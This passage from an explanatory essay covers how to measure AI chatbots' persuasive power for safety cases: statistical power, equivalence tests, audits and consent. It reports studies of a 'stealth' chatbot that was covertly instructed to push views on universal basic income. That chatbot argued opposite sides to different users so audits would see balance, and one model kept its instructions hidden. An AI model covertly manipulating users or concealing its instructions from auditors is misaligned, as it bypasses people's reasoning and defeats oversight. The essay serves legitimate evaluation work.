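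The same reasoning applies to a persuasion test in which a model fails to change minds. Suppose this result is 90% likely if the model is unpersuasive, and 60% likely if the model could be persuasive but the testers gave it a poor prompt. A reviewer who initially thought these two explanations equally likely should end up only 60% confident that the model is unpersuasive (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)).

### What a survey experiment can estimate

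For the capability sub-claim, a survey experiment is usually more likely to overstate the danger than to understate it, because participants pay attention, nobody argues the other side, and researchers measure the effect before it has faded. If a model persuades hardly anyone under these conditions, the same kind of conversation will probably be no more persuasive outside the study.

A survey experiment can't estimate harm, however. A shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale could be beneficial if the chatbot used accurate evidence to correct a mistake. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people as a process because it bypasses their ability to reason, even when it fails to change their minds. It can also harm them through its outcome, if they end up with a belief or decision that is bad for them. An agreement rating measures neither. To estimate harm, researchers would also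 need to know whether the arguments were honest, how many people would encounter them and what those people would do as a result.

The capability estimate can also be too low, which is likely when testers don't try hard enough to make the model persuasive. In the health experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, people who talked with a chatbot that had no manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their existing preference than people who read the cards. The researchers suggest that the model's built-in caution about health may have made it less engaging, and participants did rate it as more repetitive on health than on other subjects. Someone who removed that caution might get a very different result.

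A study of a single short conversation may miss effects that build up with use. Chen and colleagues tested one conversation per person and expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them. Velez and colleagues found no such growth over eight weeks, but their chatbot mentioned its topic only in passing. Neither study shows what would happen if someone discussed politics openly with a trusted chatbot every week.

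Measuring only attitudes can also lead developers to test the wrong prompt. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, supplying facts about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, while a prompt that combined all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. A developer that chose its prompt by attitude change could therefore have underestimated the effect on signing by almost a third.

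The result may also depend on which side the model argues. Across the models in their 2026 benchmark, Chen and colleagues found substantially larger effects when chatbots argued for a policy than when they argued against one. The benchmark covered only two issues, so the choice of policies may explain the difference. Still, a developer that tests only one side of one issue could easily underestimate how persuasive a model can be.

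### How many people a study needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, while accepting a 5% risk of a false positive. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from 80% power. Because the formula squares *d*, detecting an effect one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many people. If a measure of attitudes taken before the experiment explains 64% of the variation in later answers, researchers need 36% as many people.

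| Effect to detect | People per group | People per group with the earlier measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD, one overt conversation | 121 | 44 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 565 |
| 0.03 SD, roughly the stealth effect | 17,400 | 6,300 |

A laboratory can study overt conversations with a few hundred participants, but it needs thousands to detect effects as small as those of stealth persuasion. With a standard error of 0.018 SD, Velez and colleagues had 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.05 SD on a two-sided test, but a little under 50% power to detect an effect of 0.034 SD, the size they estimated.

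Tests of safeguards also need large samples. Suppose a warning halves the effect of a conversation, from 0.36 to 0.18 SD. The warning might also change the answers of people who hear no arguments, so researchers need four groups: a persuasive or a neutral conversation, each with or without the warning. To detect the halving, they need about 970 people per group, or nearly 3,900 in total, which is 16 times the 242 needed to detect the original effect.

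### Why "no significant effect" is not "no effect"

An experiment can miss a real effect if it has too few participants. With 121 people per group and no measure of their views beforehand, researchers would detect a true effect of 0.03 SD only about 6% of the time, barely above the false-positive rate. If their estimate were exactly 0.03 SD, the confidence interval would run from −0.22 to 0.28 SD. A developer could therefore truthfully report "no significant effect" even though the data were compatible with a serious one.

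Researchers often mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", almost all of which relied on a nonsignificant result. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, re-examined the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in leading economics journals. Between 36% and 63% of these estimates failed even lenient tests of whether the effect was close to zero.

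Fitzgerald used *equivalence tests*, which reverse the usual burden of proof. Researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter. They then assume that the true effect is at least that large and check whether the data are surprising enough to reject this assumption. The standard version sets a limit in each direction, positive and negative. Researchers can run it by calculating a 90% confidence interval and checking that all of it lies between the two limits.

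For safety, usually only the upper limit matters. The 95% interval for the stealth chatbot extended up to 0.069 SD, so the data are evidence against any larger effect of that chatbot on those participants. The 90% interval ran from about 0.004 to 0.064 SD. The chatbot would therefore have passed a hypothetical regulatory limit of 0.10 SD, even though its effect was significantly above zero on the researchers' one-sided test. It would have failed a limit of 0.05 SD, although the estimate itself was lower than that.

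A developer can use the same approach to compare a new model with an old one. Google had 421 people talk to either Gemini 3 Pro or the previous model and found no significant difference between the two. Suppose the models are equally persuasive and about half of their users change their answers. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of more than 5 percentage points in the new model's favour, Google would need about 1,240 people per model, or about six times as many people in total as it had.

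### What limit would be acceptable, and who should set it?

*What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) explains that a study is unlikely to pass an equivalence test with a very narrow limit, while passing one with a very wide limit is meaningless. A developer that saw the stealth results first could pick 0.07 SD as its limit and pass. Whoever sets the limit should therefore publish it before anyone collects data.

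Medical researchers sometimes base the limit on patients' experiences. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a 100-millimetre scale for back pain on which patients say they feel slightly better after a change of about 9 mm. This method would not work for persuasion, because people are poor judges of how much a message has changed their minds, and because a shift too small for any one person to notice can decide an election.

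The limit could instead be based on the consequences for the public. Suppose 40% of voters use the most popular chatbot, and a legislature decides that no company's chatbot should be able to shift a national vote by more than half a percentage point. The average shift among users then has to stay below 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25 points. On the yes-or-no question in the stealth experiment, the interval extended up to 3.7 points, so the experiment could not show that the chatbot met this standard. If participants' opinions were not measured beforehand, a test that could show this would need about 20,000 people per group even if the true effect were zero, which may make it very expensive.

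Developers shouldn't set the limit alone, since a lenient one would make their products easier to release, but someone has to set it. Barrett and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's safety case never defined "severe harm". The company had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts as severe. Barrett and colleagues replied that, without an agreed definition, the company must at least say what its own case covers. They had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion.

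For elections, a legislature or an independent electoral authority has the best claim to decide how much persuasion risk is acceptable, because voters can hold legislatures to account and both bodies serve all parties. Developers and researchers could advise on what studies can detect. Some conduct, such as secretly instructing a chatbot to favour a candidate, may not deserve any tolerance.

### A combined programme

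No single study covers every part of a persuasion safety case, so developers and regulators need several kinds. For each major model, they could run survey experiments that compare a persuasive version of the model with a neutral conversation and a skilled human persuader, and record both stated attitudes and an act such as signing a real petition. A pilot study should compare several prompts so that the main experiment tests the most persuasive one, and the researchers should contact participants again after a month.

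These studies should be *preregistered*, meaning that the researchers publish their planned analyses before seeing the results. They can still change the plan, but readers can see what changed. Velez and colleagues list six departures from their plan. In one, they had already seen preliminary results when they checked whether some participants had received enough extra persuasion to make certain comparisons worthwhile. Another was the cancelled follow-up survey. Funders could prevent such cancellations by paying for follow-ups in advance, whatever the first results are.

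The experiments need to run alongside a count of exposure. Companies could report how many people discuss an election with AI each week, as well as the number of conversations, and give the error rates of the software that classifies those conversations. The reporting would need to continue up to polling day, because political use rises sharply as the vote approaches.

To measure effects across a population, outside researchers need to work with real platforms, because a company with millions of users could recruit enough participants. Velez and colleagues sent 4.97 million invitations to get 3,160 participants, and they would have needed nearly three times as many participants to have 80% power to detect an effect of 0.03 SD. At the same response rate, that would take about 14 million invitations, but only 12.1 million registered voters in their three states had a usable email address on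 file.

A gradual release is one way to run such an experiment. A company that plans to introduce a new model could give it to a random half of users two months early, while outside researchers survey both halves about politics. The experiment would only expose people to a model that the company already planned to release. The researchers should choose the survey questions, check the random assignment and have the right to publish whatever they find. This design only compares the new model with the old one, so it can't measure any influence that both share.

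Audits can reveal covert persuasion, but they don't measure its effect. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot's covert persuasion must show in its answers, so outsiders who regularly send it the same questions could notice a change. Asking the chatbot about its instructions may not work, since one model in their study kept them confidential.

Auditors would also have to ask about the right topics. The stealth chatbot mentioned a universal basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, mostly when people raised jobs or money. If auditors held 100 ordinary conversations with it, they would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one mention. But it argued against the policy with supporters and for it with opponents, so its average answer could have looked balanced. Auditors therefore need accounts with different political histories, and those accounts have to look ordinary, or the company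 could give them special treatment.

All of this evidence goes out of date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases need careful attention throughout a system's life. In their example, Buhl and colleagues include a margin for a year of better prompts and tools and for some further training, and they require a new safety case once improvements exceed that margin. Barrett and colleagues add that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that a safety case assumes a model lacks. The same is true of persuasion, because customers want chatbots that are quick, knowledgeable and good at explaining things.

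Chen and colleagues call for continuous benchmarking as models improve. Developers should also retest when they update a model without renaming it, since two releases of GPT-4o differed considerably in persuasiveness. New features such as memory or a more natural voice could also affect persuasiveness, as could changes in how the chatbot handles political questions.

### Consent, secrecy and cost

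Telling participants that a chatbot will try to persuade them can make them resist, but experimenting on people without telling them provoked justified anger on Reddit. As a compromise, Velez and colleagues used a consent form that said participants might be exposed to persuasive information but didn't mention the topic or the method. Two university ethics offices ruled the study exempt from full review. The researchers also set up instant alerts so they could respond to sensitive or unsafe conversations.

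Researchers who deceive participants owe them an explanation afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure participants understood what had been false. This makes lasting effects hard to measure, because a follow-up would show what people think after learning about the experiment. Delaying the explanation until after the follow-up leaves people misled for longer. Using honest arguments about real policies reduces this problem because participants have fewer false beliefs to correct.

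An election experiment also affects people who never agreed to take part. If researchers gave a persuasive chatbot to 100,000 voters and it shifted their votes by 1 percentage point, about 1,000 votes would change in an election whose result applies to everyone. Researchers can avoid this by testing persuasion about a policy that isn't on the ballot, although the results may then be less informative about voting. Experiments that reduce political influence, for example by removing a slant from some users' answers, are easier to defend than experiments that add it.

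Public documents alone leave large gaps in what outsiders can check. Barrett and colleagues could review Google DeepMind's case only because the company had published it, and they still couldn't tell which employees would use the model, for what purposes or with what oversight. But companies have good reasons to protect users' conversations, and publishing the most persuasive prompts would help people who want to misuse them. A regulator could give accredited researchers confidential access and require them to publish their methods and results without private data.

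The cost is substantial but not prohibitive for a large developer. Velez and colleagues offered $4 for each week of regular use, $2 for each weekly survey and $10 for the final survey. A participant who used the chatbot regularly for all eight treatment weeks and answered all seven weekly surveys and the final one would have earned $56. Payments to the 3,160 participants would therefore have totaled at most about $177,000, not counting the warm-up, staff or computing. The review by Barrett and colleagues took six people about a day a week for three months.

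Time limits these studies more than money does, because developers can't delay every minor update for an eight-week experiment, and a newer model may replace the one tested before the results are ready. Developers could run short experiments before each release and longer field studies on a regular schedule, with extra ones before major elections. Smaller companies could share the cost of testing a model they all build on, but each would still need its own figures for reach, because the same model may answer thousands of political questions in one product and almost none in another.
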